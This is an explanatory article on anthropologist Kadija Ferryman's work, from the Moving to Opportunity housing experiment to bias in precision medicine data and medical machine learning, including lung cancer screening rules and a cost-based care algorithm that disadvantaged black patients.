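# Kadija Ferryman: anthropologist of race, health data and medical AI

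## Training in anthropology and early research on public housing

Kadija Ferryman is a cultural anthropologist who studies how race enters health data and the technologies that use them, from genomics to electronic health records and artificial intelligence. The Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health lists her as an assistant professor in its Department of Health Policy and Management. She is also core faculty at the university's Berman Institute of Bioethics, according to her profile at Data & Society, the New York research institute where she did her postdoctoral work.

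Ferryman worked on public housing policy for six years before going to graduate school and later turning to medicine. Her most detailed early publications, from 2008, are about a federal experiment that helped poor families move to better-off neighborhoods but mostly failed to get their children into better schools.

### Race as a social classification

Cultural anthropologists study how groups of people live and what they take for granted, including what they count as an illness. They usually use ethnography, which involves spending months with the people they study, observing them, asking questions, and recording both what they do and what they say they do. Anthropologists can use this method in a laboratory or a hospital's records office as well as in a village. Ferryman explained on *Bioethics in the Margins*, Johnson and Barwise's podcast, that the discipline's attention to beliefs,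 values and power shapes how she examines health technologies.

Most anthropologists treat race as a social classification, a way of sorting people that societies invented, that varies between countries and decades, and that laws and official forms keep in use. Racial groups don't match sharp biological divisions, since most human genetic variation lies within them. Race still has a large effect on health. If governments, lenders and landlords sort people by race and steer one group toward neighborhoods with more violence and fewer services, that group will on average be sicker, as its blood pressure readings and death records will show.

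A health disparity is a difference in health or care between social groups, such as racial groups, that results from social disadvantage. Old people have more heart disease than young people, but a gap due to age isn't a disparity in this sense. Disparities are harder to establish than plain differences, because someone has to show that disadvantage produced the gap. Ferryman is also interested in how people are classified into social groups. Her Social Science Research Council profile, *Kadija Ferryman*, describes her as studying how technologies "mediate the production of social difference" as well as disparities in health. On that view, a medical database can help create racial categories while appearing only to record them.

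### Yale and the Urban Institute

Ferryman earned a bachelor's degree in anthropology at Yale. In *Kadija Ferryman ’96* (2023), an interview in the alumnae bulletin of her old school, Chapin, she traced her choice of subject to a medical anthropology lecture early in her time at Yale. The professor discussed people who startle easily, which is considered a medical condition in some places but not by American doctors. (The best-known case in the anthropological literature is *latah*, in Malaysia and Indonesia.) Ferryman realized that she could study such differences through anthropology.

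Ferryman's thesis advisor suggested going straight on to a doctorate, but she wanted to work first and found a research job at the Urban Institute, a nonpartisan think tank in Washington, D.C. There she mainly studied the transformation of public housing. Federal policy in the 1990s had strongly promoted demolishing and rebuilding the most run-down projects, and Ferryman studied the effects on children, families and older adults, according to the Center for Critical Race and Digital Studies' *Kadija Ferryman*. The earliest publication it lists is a nine-author Urban Institute report from March 2002, led by Avis Vidal. Ferryman told Chapin that she was proud of a study of people without stable housing who were staying temporarily in apartments that the authorities had already emptied and closed.

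### The Moving to Opportunity experiment

By 2008 Ferryman was a doctoral candidate at the New School for Social Research in New York, and still an Urban Institute research associate. That year she published two papers with Xavier de Souza Briggs, a sociologist and planner at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Susan Popkin of the Urban Institute and María Rendón, then a doctoral candidate at Harvard. The longer one is by de Souza Briggs, Ferryman and colleagues (2008), *Why Did the Moving to Opportunity Experiment Not Get Young People into Better Schools?* The shorter, a policy brief with Ferryman as first author, is by Ferryman, de Souza Briggs and colleagues (2008), *Do Better Neighborhoods for MTO Families Mean Better Schools?*

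Moving to Opportunity grew out of Chicago's Gautreaux desegregation program, which had helped about 7,000 very poor black families move, many of them to mostly white, middle-income suburbs. Children who went to the suburbs were later more likely to finish high school and go on to college than children whose families had moved within the city. But Gautreaux was not a controlled experiment, and its first evaluators did not follow families who failed to move or who came back. Parents who manage to leave a housing project may also be more likely to check homework, so researchers who compare movers with others can easily attribute the parents' influence to the neighborhood.

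In 1994 the Department of Housing and Urban Development set out to remove that doubt, with $70 million from Congress and sites in Baltimore, Boston, Chicago, Los Angeles and New York. Just over 4,600 eligible families from public housing in high-poverty areas volunteered, most of them black or Hispanic. The program assigned them to three groups at random, so any later difference between the groups should come from what each was offered. Families in the control group kept their public housing and got no new help. A second group received an ordinary federal rent subsidy, the Section 8 voucher, which they could use anywhere in the private market. The experimental group received counseling, help with the housing search, and a voucher they could use only in a neighborhood where under 10 percent of residents were poor at the 1990 census, and they had to stay there for at least a year.

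Of the 1,820 families in the experimental group, 860 (47 percent) found an apartment and moved. The other 53 percent count in the results all the same. Four to seven years after the assignment, Larry Orr and colleagues evaluated the outcomes for the government. These are some of their figures, as de Souza Briggs and colleagues reproduce them:

| | Control group | Effect of the offer | Effect on families who moved |
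|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils on free lunch in the child's school | 65.7% | 6.6 points lower | 13 points lower |
| White pupils | 10.6% | 4 points higher | 8.9 points higher |
| Pupils with limited English | 16.8% | 2.7 points lower | 5.8 points lower |
| Child's reading score | 497.31 | 0.92 higher | 2.04 higher |
| Child's mathematics score | 501.23 | 0.22 higher | 0.49 higher |

The "effect of the offer" compares the whole experimental group, whether or not they moved, with the control group. The last column shows the difference attributed only to the families who moved, which is roughly twice as large because about half the group moved. The differences in school make-up are statistically significant but small, and those in test scores are indistinguishable from zero. Fewer than 10 percent of experimental-group children, and only 14 percent of those whose families had moved, attended a school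 at or above the state average in test scores. In the suburban Gautreaux sample, 88 percent had attended schools at or above the national average.

### Why better neighborhoods did not bring better schools

Much of the explanation is geographic. American school quality varies mainly between districts, and 80 percent of the experimental group stayed in their original district, as did 70 percent of those who moved. The movers who stayed went to a less poor part of the same troubled school system. Leaving the district helped somewhat. Of the children who left, 20 percent were in a school at or above the state average, compared with 8 percent of those who stayed. But the new districts were typically older suburbs where poverty was rising.

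The gains then shrank as two-thirds of the families who had reached a low-poverty neighborhood moved again, usually to a poorer one. The most common reason was trouble with the apartment or the landlord, and the program offered no counseling for a second move. About 70 percent of the control group had also left public housing, so the experiment no longer compared families who moved with families who stayed. Even so, families who moved with the experimental voucher still lived in neighborhoods about half as poor, on average, as the control group's.

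Surveys could establish all this, but explaining what parents were thinking took anthropological work. The two papers draw on the Three-City Study, for which researchers interviewed parents, adolescents and young adults from 122 randomly selected families in Boston, Los Angeles and New York in 2004 and 2005. They conducted 276 interviews, in English, Spanish and Cambodian. Fieldworkers then visited 39 of the families repeatedly over six to eight months.

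One of these families was headed by Danielle (a pseudonym), a black single mother who used the experimental voucher to leave a Boston housing project. She first moved to a mostly white suburb where, she told the researchers, neighbors took their children indoors when hers came out to play. The family then spent five years in Brockton, a suburb they liked. When her third child was born, Danielle wanted another bedroom, but the first apartment she found was full of rats. She hurried to get out of the lease and took what was available, which was back in inner-city Boston. Her daughters immediately missed the Brockton schools, and the elder, aged 12, described sitting in class doing nothing. Danielle had chosen the new school on the recommendation of a cousin who still lived in the projects.

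De Souza Briggs and colleagues call this "information poverty" and regard it as their most consistent finding. Among parents who chose a school instead of accepting the assigned one, only one in six mentioned a formal source of information such as a teacher. Most relied on relatives and friends who knew as little as they did, and their new neighbors remained polite strangers. A New York father and his daughter, who wanted to be a pediatrician, went through the city's long list of schools and chose the Academy of Health Careers because of its name. They did not know that its graduation rate was 40 percent until the fieldworker pointed it out.

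Parents also had priorities other than test scores. In the survey, 55 percent of the experimental group gave getting away from drugs and gangs as their main reason for wanting to move, and 16 percent gave better schools. The program did move families to safer neighborhoods. The violent crime rate around those who moved fell from 39.8 to 11.2 per 1,000 residents. For those who had moved again, it rose to 22.2, still 44 percent below where they began. Some parents also put safety first when choosing a school. A few kept a child in a dangerous school near the old project because the child knew the gang colors there and had friends for protection. Work schedules also affected where children went to school. One Los Angeles mother drove a school bus and had to be at work at 4:30 in the morning, so her daughter slept at the grandmother's during the week and went to school from there.

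These choices probably explain less of the result than the space they take up in the two papers suggests. Seventy-one percent of the children attended their assigned school throughout, so for most families the address determined the school. About one in seven of the parents who did choose seemed to put safety above everything else, which in a sample of 122 families may be half a dozen people. The researchers acknowledge the small numbers and warn that their case studies cannot show how common a pattern is. They also call the safety-first attitude "a well-founded logic" for parents with such a history, which makes the finding harder to read as a criticism of poor people's culture. Information poverty and the priority on safety were equally common in all three groups, so moving had not changed either.

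Ferryman and colleagues object to using a neighborhood's 1990 poverty rate as a proxy for opportunity, and want programs to target places with high-performing schools directly. Since those places are often mostly white, this means confronting discrimination in decisions about where affordable housing goes. They also ask for counseling that covers schools and continues after the first move.

Later research found more benefits from the experiment. In 2016 the economists Raj Chetty, Nathaniel Hendren and Lawrence Katz used tax records to follow the children into adulthood. Those who were under 13 when their families moved with the experimental voucher earned about 31 percent more in their mid-twenties than their counterparts in the control group, and were more likely to have gone to college. Children who moved as teenagers did not gain in this way and may have lost a little. Jens Ludwig and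 colleagues had already found, in 2011, less diabetes and less extreme obesity among women whose families had been offered the experimental voucher. Within its limits, the 2008 account of the schools still holds. It seems that a neighborhood can help a young child even when the school is not much better, and the age pattern fits Ferryman and her co-authors' emphasis on length of exposure.

### From segregation to genomic data

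Ferryman told Chapin that her housing research taught her about the "cascading effects of racial segregation policies", which run from people's economic and educational opportunities to their health. A decision about where black families may live affects the schools their children attend and the violence around them, and some of the resulting harm eventually appears in medical records as a diagnosis.

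Ferryman became interested in data later, during her doctorate. NYU Tandon's *Spotlight on Kadija Ferryman*, a profile from the engineering school where she went on to teach, traces this interest to the excitement over the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read the full sequence of human DNA. She saw ethical pitfalls in holding such data because people could misread or misuse them. The project had announced its finished sequence in 2003, so by the time she was a doctoral candidate, the open questions were largely about what to do with it.

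Race was one of those questions, and Ferryman pointed out to Johnson and Barwise that different scientific communities drew strikingly different conclusions about it from the sequencing of the genome. When President Clinton announced the draft sequence in 2000, he stressed that all people are more than 99.9 percent alike genetically. In the public debate of the period, some scientists took this to mean that race had no biological basis. Others searched the remaining fraction for variants that might explain why certain diseases are more common in some racial groups. More sequencing could not settle the disagreement by itself, because the two sides differed over what the racial categories represented.

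Ferryman co-authored genomics papers from 2013, several with Carol Horowitz, a physician at Mount Sinai in New York who works on health disparities. The first one listed by the Center for Critical Race and Digital Studies, by Andrea Hartzler and colleagues in *Genetics in Medicine*, is about bringing genomic information into electronic health records. A 2014 paper by Gail Jarvik and many co-authors is about which genomic results researchers should return to study participants.

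Ferryman's doctorate took nine years. When Chapin asked which accomplishments made her proudest, she named her dissertation first and recalled that nothing external had forced her to meet deadlines. After the doctorate, she spent two years as a postdoctoral scholar at Data & Society, where she led a study of precision medicine.

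## Data & Society and the Fairness in Precision Medicine study

Ferryman's project at Data & Society, Fairness in Precision Medicine, was a one-year study of how bias could enter precision medicine research, which was then just starting. Her co-principal investigator was danah boyd, the technology scholar who founded the institute, according to Larry Au and Jade Tan's write-up of a talk Ferryman gave at Columbia University in November 2017. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a large American health charity, funded the work. Mikaela Pitcan, also a researcher at the institute, co-wrote the report. By November 2018 the institute was calling Ferryman a researcher instead of a postdoctoral scholar.

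### Precision medicine in 2017

To most hospital doctors, precision medicine meant cancer genetics, specifically sequencing a tumor's DNA to see which drug might work on it. The federal Precision Medicine Initiative, which President Obama announced in January 2015, was broader, with $215 million in funding and a plan to study a million people. *What is Precision Medicine?* (Ferryman and Pitcan, 2018), a primer for general readers, traces the idea to the Human Genome Project and the hope that knowing more about genetics would make treatment more personal.

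In their main report, *Fairness in Precision Medicine*, Ferryman and Pitcan (2018) define precision medicine as combining many sources of data to produce individualized insights about health and disease. Under this definition, the data can include an air quality reading from someone's apartment as well as their genome. They imagine a doctor who can look up a patient's medical history, DNA and activity tracker data, along with information about their housing, water and friendships, and who knows which illnesses the patient is likely to develop before symptoms appear.

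In 2017 the big American projects were still collecting data. The largest was All of Us, the million-volunteer study run by the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Project Baseline, run by Alphabet's health company Verily with Duke and Stanford, aimed to follow 10,000 people for five years. New York University's Human Project planned to enroll 10,000 New Yorkers and collect their financial records too, and the American Heart Association was studying people who had survived cardiac events. Ferryman's team also published a map of three of these projects, leaving out New York University's. According to *Fairness in Precision Medicine*, the project's web page at Data & Society, the map shows the institutions tied to each one as grantees and sub-grantees.

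### Twenty-one interviews

None of these projects had results that anyone could check for bias, so Ferryman and Pitcan asked people who knew how health data are made. They sought biomedical researchers, bioethicists, technologists and patient advocates, and interviewed 21 people for 45 to 90 minutes each between May and September 2017. The interviews were semi-structured, meaning that the researchers had a list of topics but let the conversation depart from it. They also went to conferences and read the projects' documents.

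The researchers found their 21 interviewees by snowball sampling, which starts with people the researchers already know and follows their contacts. This is a quick way into a new field, but it tends to reach people in the same circle. Three of the 21 worked at Mount Sinai's medical school in New York, where Ferryman's earlier co-author Carol Horowitz was based. Only two were patient advocates, which the researchers regret in the report. They also did not keep interviewing until new themes stopped appearing, the usual stopping point in this kind of work. They present the results as "empirical, partial, and situated viewpoints", and the results don't show how common a worry was among, say, software engineers.

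Ferryman and Pitcan also warn that they assessed potential risks and did not identify actual harms. They ask readers to check, for each concern, whether evidence shows that the risk leads to harm and what the projects are already doing about it. This caveat is important to the findings because some interviewees described data they handled every week, while others imagined future policy.

### Bias in the datasets

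The researchers deliberately left the word "bias" undefined in the interviews. Computer scientists usually mean a systematic error in a dataset or model, while doctors and social scientists often mean prejudice against a group. One can exist without the other. For example, if one hospital records admissions an hour later than another, the data contain an error, but it produces a health disparity only if the two hospitals serve different groups. The report uses the word in both senses, and Ferryman later argued against the word itself.

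Several interviewees expected precision medicine to focus mostly on genes, even though its promoters also talked about housing and air. The computer scientist James Faghmous called genetic data "low hanging fruit" because they are plentiful and the methods for analyzing them are established. The philosopher James Tabery worried that looking for causes only in genes would lead people to look for solutions only there. Genetic results can also be inconsistent between companies. Sabrina Suckiel, a genetic counselor, explained that one testing company may report a variant as probably disease-causing while another reports it as being of unknown significance. Studies that pool old test results therefore include these differing judgments.

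In *The Risks of Bias and Inequities in Precision Oncology Care*, a talk for the National Academies that October, Ferryman (2018) cited evidence that harm had already occurred. A 2016 paper by Arjun Manrai and colleagues on hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle, reported that laboratories had told some patients, several of them black, that they carried a disease-causing variant. The variants turned out to be harmless and fairly common among black Americans, whom the original studies had hardly included as controls. Simulations suggested that even a small number of black controls would probably have prevented the mistake.

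The electronic health record (EHR), a clinic or hospital's digital file on a patient, drew the most detailed complaints. American hospitals use it largely to bill insurers. Ferryman and Pitcan cite research by Kathleen Pine and Melissa Mazmanian, who described clinicians filling in the record after providing care and fitting events to the software's options. The resulting record is good enough to produce a billing code but may be a poor account of the visit. Christy Collins, whose daughter has a rare genetic syndrome, pointed out that the physical features that identify the syndrome hardly appear in her daughter's record because they are not medical problems that anyone treats.

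Even a diagnosis in the record can be hard to interpret. Jake Marcus, a Google software engineer who built models to predict patients' outcomes, contrasted death, which is a clear label, with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that doctors define in different ways. An international task force had rewritten the definition of sepsis in 2016, but Medicare's hospital quality measure kept an older one, so the same patient could count as a case in one dataset and not in another.

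Some people hardly appear in the records at all. Someone without insurance who sees a doctor once in five years leaves a thin file, or several in systems that cannot exchange data because the vendors have little interest in letting them. Stefan Zajic, a biomedical researcher, envied Britain, where the National Health Service could link a patient's genome to decades of records. The bioethicist Lisa Parker expected the old problem of unequal access to care to become a problem of unequal data. People who get less care have less of it recorded, however anyone behaves, so this seems to me the firmest of the EHR findings.

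The projects responded to these problems mainly by recruiting more minority participants, usually by census category. The interviewees approved of the aim but doubted that the categories were adequate. A census group includes people of very different ancestry, so a study can meet its racial target and still miss most of the genetic variation within the group. But ignoring the categories would hide the effects of racism on people's health, and Ferryman and Pitcan do not think researchers can just drop them.

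Paul Glimcher, a neuroscientist at New York University, used Project Baseline as an example of the problem with representation. A study that recruits in Palo Alto may enroll enough African Americans to meet a target, he argued, but they are unlikely to resemble African Americans in the rest of the country. Glimcher had a competing interest, because the institute he directed ran the rival Human Project. Ferryman and Pitcan put the objection to the Baseline team, who replied that they were also recruiting in Los Angeles, North Carolina and across the Bay Area. The objection still applies to any study of volunteers, because even a representative dataset, in which groups appear in the same proportions as in the population, can contain unusual members of each group.

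### The lung cancer screening example

Karriem Watson, who worked on community research at the University of Illinois Cancer Center, supplied the report's best-known example. Watson said the guidelines for lung cancer screening came from the National Lung Screening Trial, in which only 4 percent of about 53,000 participants were African American. When Watson offered screening in Chicago's black neighborhoods, most of the people who came had not smoked enough to qualify.

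In the interview Watson gave the threshold as "30 packs per year", and Ferryman repeated the phrase on her slides in October 2018. The actual criterion was 30 pack-years. One pack-year is a pack of 20 cigarettes a day for a year, so:

pack-years = (cigarettes per day ÷ 20) × years of smoking

The slip matters because 30 packs a year is fewer than two cigarettes a day, a threshold nearly every smoker would meet. Two 58-year-olds who both started smoking at 18 and still smoke can illustrate what the real rule did.

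| | Smoker A | Smoker B |
|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes per day | 20 | 10 |
| Years of smoking | 40 | 40 |
| Pack-years | 40 | 20 |
| Under the 2013 guideline (ages 55 to 80, at least 30 pack-years) | Eligible | Not eligible |
| Under the 2021 guideline (ages 50 to 80, at least 20 pack-years) | Eligible | Eligible |

Under the older rule, smoker B would have had to keep smoking until 78 to qualify.

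Black smokers in the United States are more often like smoker B, smoking fewer cigarettes a day on average. Christopher Haiman and colleagues found in 2006 that, at lower levels of smoking, black smokers had a higher risk of lung cancer than white smokers. Melinda Aldrich and colleagues measured the guideline's effect in 2019 in a large study of mostly low-income southerners. Among smokers who developed lung cancer, 56 percent of white patients would have qualified for screening, compared with only 32 percent of black patients. Watson was therefore right about the result. Watson's explanation, that people who smoke menthols need fewer cigarettes, is weaker, because researchers using the same southern cohort had found no extra lung cancer risk from menthol.

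Ferryman and Pitcan call this a case of sample bias, which I think is only partly right. The trial excluded smoker B because it admitted only people with at least 30 pack-years. Even if 13 percent of its participants had been African American, in line with the population, they would all have been heavy smokers, and doctors would have learned nothing about smoker B. More black participants or researchers might have led someone to question the entry rule earlier, which is closer to Watson's argument.

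The report's more original point is that a guideline based on an unrepresentative study also shapes the data for later studies. People who don't meet the screening criteria get no scan, so their medical records contain none. Researchers who later use those records to study lung cancer will find few scans from lighter smokers, and among them few from black patients, and may mistake the gap for a lack of interest in screening.

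In 2021, the US Preventive Services Task Force, the expert panel whose advice largely determines what insurers must cover, lowered the thresholds to those in the table, partly because of this disparity. It estimated that the change would increase the number of eligible black adults by 107 percent and eligible white adults by 78 percent. This narrows the gap but doesn't close it. If smoker B smoked eight cigarettes a day, smoker B would have 16 pack-years and still not qualify.

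### Bias in the outcomes

The interviewees thought that precision medicine could do harm through the way people used it, even if every dataset were corrected. These worries are more speculative than their worries about data, and Ferryman and Pitcan report them as such.

Parker imagined officials using a newly discovered health risk against an already unpopular group, for example as a reason to keep out immigrants. In another scenario, the government would stop people with a high risk of asthma who depended on public money for their housing from living in polluted cities, supposedly for their own good. The subject was familiar to Ferryman, who had spent six years on public housing. Parker saw a precedent in workplace wellness programs, which reward employees for reducing their health risks and could come to penalize those who don't. The federal law against genetic discrimination covers health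 insurance and employment but leaves out life insurance.

Unequal health literacy is a less dramatic but more likely danger. Bradford Hesse of the National Cancer Institute expected people who struggle with numbers to make bad decisions when given a personal risk score. Patients with good insurance, good English and time to read would get most of the benefit, and the gap between them and everyone else could widen even if the scores were equally accurate for all.

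The objection that best fits Ferryman's earlier work is about responsibility. A report that tells one person what to eat and how far to walk can make illness seem like that person's fault. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan complained that researchers look for obesity genes while nobody restricts sugary drinks or asks why restaurants serve such large portions. Others saw an opportunity in the same data. Shawneequa Callier, a lawyer and bioethicist, hoped that measuring people's surroundings would make those surroundings harder to ignore and early action easier. Both could be right, since the outcome depends on whether anyone with the power to clean up the air sees the data.

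Despite these worries, few of the interviewees opposed precision medicine. They mostly wanted it to work and listed the obstacles. Interviews with more patients, or with people who had refused to take part in medical research, might have revealed more doubt about the goal.

### From health records to AI

About two of the report's 54 pages cover machine learning. Marcus explained that before training a model, engineers and doctors have to agree on how to define a condition such as sepsis, and that another team might well define it differently. The software then learns to predict the condition as the team defined it. Ferryman and Pitcan wrote that algorithmic bias was "not a major issue now" in the field, but that researchers should deal with it before it became widespread. They added that algorithms could also help detect bias, for example when researchers analyze records to find which groups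 receive different end-of-life care.

The first of these judgments looks too relaxed in hindsight. In October 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a commercial algorithm that American health systems were using to choose patients for extra help. It predicted costs instead of sickness. Since hospitals and insurers had spent less on black patients, those patients had to be sicker than white ones to get the same score. A reader of the report's pages on billing data would expect this kind of error, and the algorithm was already in use when the report came out. Obermeyer and colleagues found the error by analyzing patient records, which supports the second judgment.

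Ferryman was quickly moving toward AI. At Columbia she had already urged people concerned with precision medicine to follow the debate on algorithmic bias, and suggested that bioethics and data ethics could learn from each other. In April 2018 she wrote a post for the institute's blog with Elaine Nsoesie, a researcher at the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation who uses online data to study disease. They asked whether researchers could still use internet data ethically after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users without their knowledge. They kept working together, and the Center for Critical Race and Digital Studies lists a 2020 paper on Twitter discussions of miscarriage and preterm birth that they wrote with five others.

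AI became the main subject in November 2018, in an op-ed by Ferryman and Robert Winn, a physician at Watson's cancer center. *Artificial intelligence can entrench disparities*, published in The Cancer Letter, starts from the programmers' rule "garbage in, garbage out", meaning that bad data give bad results, and argues that bad data will harm some groups more than others, including people with patchy medical records. Ferryman and Winn doubted that having a doctor check the software's output would be enough, because a doctor who already believes that certain patients don't follow instructions will readily accept a program's prediction that they won't.

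In their op-ed, Ferryman and Winn go further than the report by describing a cancer database that includes plenty of black patients, many of whom were diagnosed late because of past inequities. Software trained on the database could treat advanced disease as a characteristic of cancer in black people rather than a result of their access to care. Recruiting more patients would only repeat the pattern, so someone has to know the history behind the data. Ferryman later developed this idea at Johns Hopkins.

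Their three principles are to put health equity first in medical AI, to address algorithmic bias with equity in mind, and to collect environmental as well as biological data. In the op-ed, they don't say how a hospital would test a product against these broad principles. The op-ed is also loose in places. They say that programs outperform radiologists at diagnosing cancer, but cite a paper that compared software with dermatologists looking at photographs of skin. They make a more interesting suggestion that people should consider not building some of these tools at all, since a cheap low-tech measure might work just as well.

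By then Ferryman also had a fellowship from Mozilla, the organization behind the Firefox browser. She was one of 25 new fellows who were to work for 10 to 12 months from September 1 on projects related to an open internet (Mozilla, 2018). Her project was an ethnography and history of electronic health records, meant to examine what the movement for open health data could achieve. While the report had treated the history of these records as a source of error, the fellowship project made that history its subject.

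### Reception and the fate of All of Us

The press covered the report within days and stated its claims more firmly than the report did. Futurism's *Tailor-Made Medicine is Pretty Biased* said that precision medicine could do more harm than good and carried "high risks" of discrimination, and its opening lines left out the report's caution about harms. Davio (2018), in *Precision Medicine Research Subject to Bias in Datasets and Outcomes*, summarized the report carefully for a managed-care journal but misrepresented its point about individual responsibility. Davio attributes to Ferryman and Pitcan the view that interventions aimed at individuals can be preferable because social problems are so complex. In the report, Parker and Faghmous say this as part of a complaint, to explain why such interventions are favored.

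The report makes few specific recommendations. It calls for more research on barriers, regulation to stop the use of health data against vulnerable people, and the involvement of patients and the public. Data & Society's summary also lists recruiting diverse participants as a recommendation, but the sentence it quotes comes from a passage about what the projects were already doing.

Ferryman had a closer view of All of Us than most critics. In her October 2018 talk, she disclosed that she received honoraria as a member of its institutional review board, the committee that checks a study's ethics. Her membership gave her some influence over the project and a modest financial tie to it. At Columbia, she had asked about such boards, "Are we the ethical conscience of a project?" Au and Tan recorded the group's fear that ethics review could become a formality.

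All of Us opened nationwide in May 2018 and enrolled a much more diverse group of participants than earlier medical research had. When its scientists described about 245,000 genomes in *Nature* in 2024, 77 percent of the participants came from groups that research had historically neglected, a broad category that includes rural and low-income people, and 46 percent belonged to racial or ethnic minorities. The paper also revived the old argument about categories when geneticists criticized one of its figures for making racial groups look like separate genetic clusters, which the underlying data did not support.

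By early 2025 the program had made data from more than 633,000 participants available to researchers. But its annual budget fell from $541 million in 2023 to about $158 million in 2025, mainly because the special funding Congress set aside in 2016 was ending. The people interviewed in 2017 had worried about whom the study would recruit. Watson had also insisted that researchers stay in touch with participants for years afterward, which is hard with less than a third of the 2023 budget.

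## NYU Tandon: ethics teaching and papers on machine learning in medicine

Ferryman joined New York University's Tandon School of Engineering in 2019, just after the Mozilla fellowship, as an industry assistant professor of technology, culture and society, according to NYU Tandon's *New faculty for 2019*. She had left by December 17, 2021, when slides for the Duke-Margolis Center for Health Policy's workshop *Understanding Bias and Fairness in AI-enabled Healthcare Software* (2021) listed her at Johns Hopkins. In her roughly two years at NYU, she taught ethics to engineering students and published two papers on machine learning in medicine, both in September 2020. She wrote one with five researchers who work on machine learning and health statistics, and the other alone.

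### Ethics for engineers

Part of Ferryman's ethics and technology course covered how gaps in data can harm women, with snow clearing in Sweden as one case. Women ride buses and trains more than men do and do more of the unpaid work of caring for relatives. They therefore make more trips with several stops, such as school, an elderly relative's home and a grocery store, and much of that travel is on foot. Ferryman told NYU Tandon that falls and other snow injuries, which disproportionately affect women, decreased after a Swedish policy change prioritized clearing pedestrian paths over major roads. The change also saved money on treatment and lost wages.

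A mild winter also reduces falls, so a drop after the change is only moderate evidence that the policy worked. It is still a good case for engineers because it shows that the old order of clearing snow could hurt women even if nobody disliked them. Ferryman's other examples included hiring software that discriminates against women and car safety features designed without regard for their typically smaller frames.

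Ferryman worked with Danya Glabau, a medical anthropologist who directed Tandon's science and technology studies program, on a model for extending ethics training beyond a single course to the whole school. According to Data & Society's *Danya Glabau*, they also wanted to involve faculty from other departments. Ferryman thought ethics belonged in design "right from the start", and she called for something similar in medical software.

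### What goes wrong before anyone trains a model

Machine learning software derives its rules from example data instead of following rules written by hand. Pew Charitable Trusts' *How FDA Regulates Artificial Intelligence in Medical Products* gives the example of chest X-rays that people have already sorted into patients with and without lung cancer. The program finds the features that best separate the two groups. Developers then test it by having it look for those features in new X-rays.

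Such a program also learns any other patterns in its examples. Black people in American emergency rooms are 40 percent less likely than white people to receive pain medication, according to an article excerpted in NYU Tandon's *A fairer way forward for AI in health care*, in which Ferryman warned that new tools could entrench such inequalities. A program trained on past prescriptions would learn to recommend less pain relief for black patients.

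*Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) reviews research on such problems. Ferryman co-wrote it with Irene Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Emma Pierson of Microsoft Research, Sherri Rose of Stanford, and Shalmali Joshi and Marzyeh Ghassemi of the Vector Institute in Toronto. They divide building a model into five stages: problem selection, data collection, outcome definition, algorithm development and what happens after deployment. Their running example is childbirth in the United States, where black mothers die at three times the rate of white mothers.

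Inequity can enter when funders decide which diseases to study. Sickle cell disease and cystic fibrosis are genetic disorders of similar severity, but sickle cell is more common in black patients and cystic fibrosis in white ones. The National Institutes of Health spends 3.4 times as much per affected person on cystic fibrosis. Endometriosis is so poorly studied that estimates of its prevalence range from 1 to 10 percent. Developers will find large, well-labeled datasets more easily for the better-funded diseases.

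At the second stage, data collection, Chen and colleagues distinguish between data losses due to the type of data and those due to who the patients are. Clinical trials exclude people through their entry rules. By one estimate, 94 percent of adults with asthma would not have qualified for the trials that define asthma treatment. Autism diagnoses among Hispanic children in California fell after federal policies required hospitals to verify citizenship, presumably because frightened parents avoided the clinics. A group may also be scarce in the data. One model for predicting acute kidney injury performed worse for women, who made up only about 6 percent of the 703,782 adults whose records were used to train it.

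One of the review's own statistics shows how hard health data are to interpret. Chen and colleagues write that American maternal mortality rose from 9.8 deaths per 100,000 live births in 2000 to 21.5 in 2014. Much of that increase came from states adding a pregnancy checkbox to their death certificates during those years, which led them to count more deaths as maternal. The racial gap in maternal mortality is real, but a model trained on the national trend would partly learn when each state changed its form.

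### Health costs as a stand-in for health needs

The third stage is choosing the outcome the model should predict. Developers often want to predict something that nobody records directly, such as how much care a patient needs, so they use a substitute. The commercial algorithm mentioned earlier, which selected patients for extra help, predicted future health costs instead. Its developers assumed that sicker patients cost more, which is generally true, but the relation between illness and cost differs by race.

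In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) compared an algorithm's scores with the bills and medical records of about 6,000 black and 43,500 white patients at a large academic hospital. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for a care program with extra nursing and appointments. At that threshold, black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. The algorithm did not use race as an input. But black patients cost about $1,800 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they had less access to care, and the algorithm therefore gave them lower scores.

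Black patients made up 17.7 percent of those who automatically qualified. To estimate what the share should have been, the researchers ran a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker black patients below it until the difference in health disappeared. The share rose to 46.5 percent. This is the study's best-known result, but it assumes that the hospital already knows how sick everyone is. A hospital has to predict that, so the researchers also trained three new models on the same data, changing only the outcome:

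| What the model predicts | Black patients in the top 3 percent of scores |
|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs, such as emergency visits | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% |

Changing the outcome nearly doubled the share of black patients without any new data. The researchers then worked with the algorithm's manufacturer on records from 3.7 million patients. Using an outcome that combined health with costs reduced their measure of bias by 84 percent.

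Chen and colleagues conclude that a developer who cares about need should predict something closer to it, such as the number of chronic diseases. That is better than cost but still imperfect, since people with less access to care have more undiagnosed illness. The case also shows that routine fairness checks can miss bias. The original algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both races, so an auditor who compared its predictions with actual costs would have passed it. The bias appeared only when Obermeyer and his co-authors compared the scores with patients' health.

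### Building and using the model

During the fourth stage, algorithm development, a model can learn a true pattern that is dangerous to act on. In one hospital dataset, pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than those without it, because doctors considered them high-risk and treated them aggressively. The models therefore predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. A hospital that used this prediction to decide whom to treat would have withdrawn the care that lowered their risk.

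Race can cause the same kind of confusion. Doctors used a calculator to estimate the chance that a woman could safely attempt a vaginal birth after a cesarean, and it gave black and Hispanic women lower odds. Earlier studies had found this correlation, but nobody had established its cause, so the calculator could lead to more surgery for these women for reasons that might have had nothing to do with their bodies. Its developers released a version without race in 2021.

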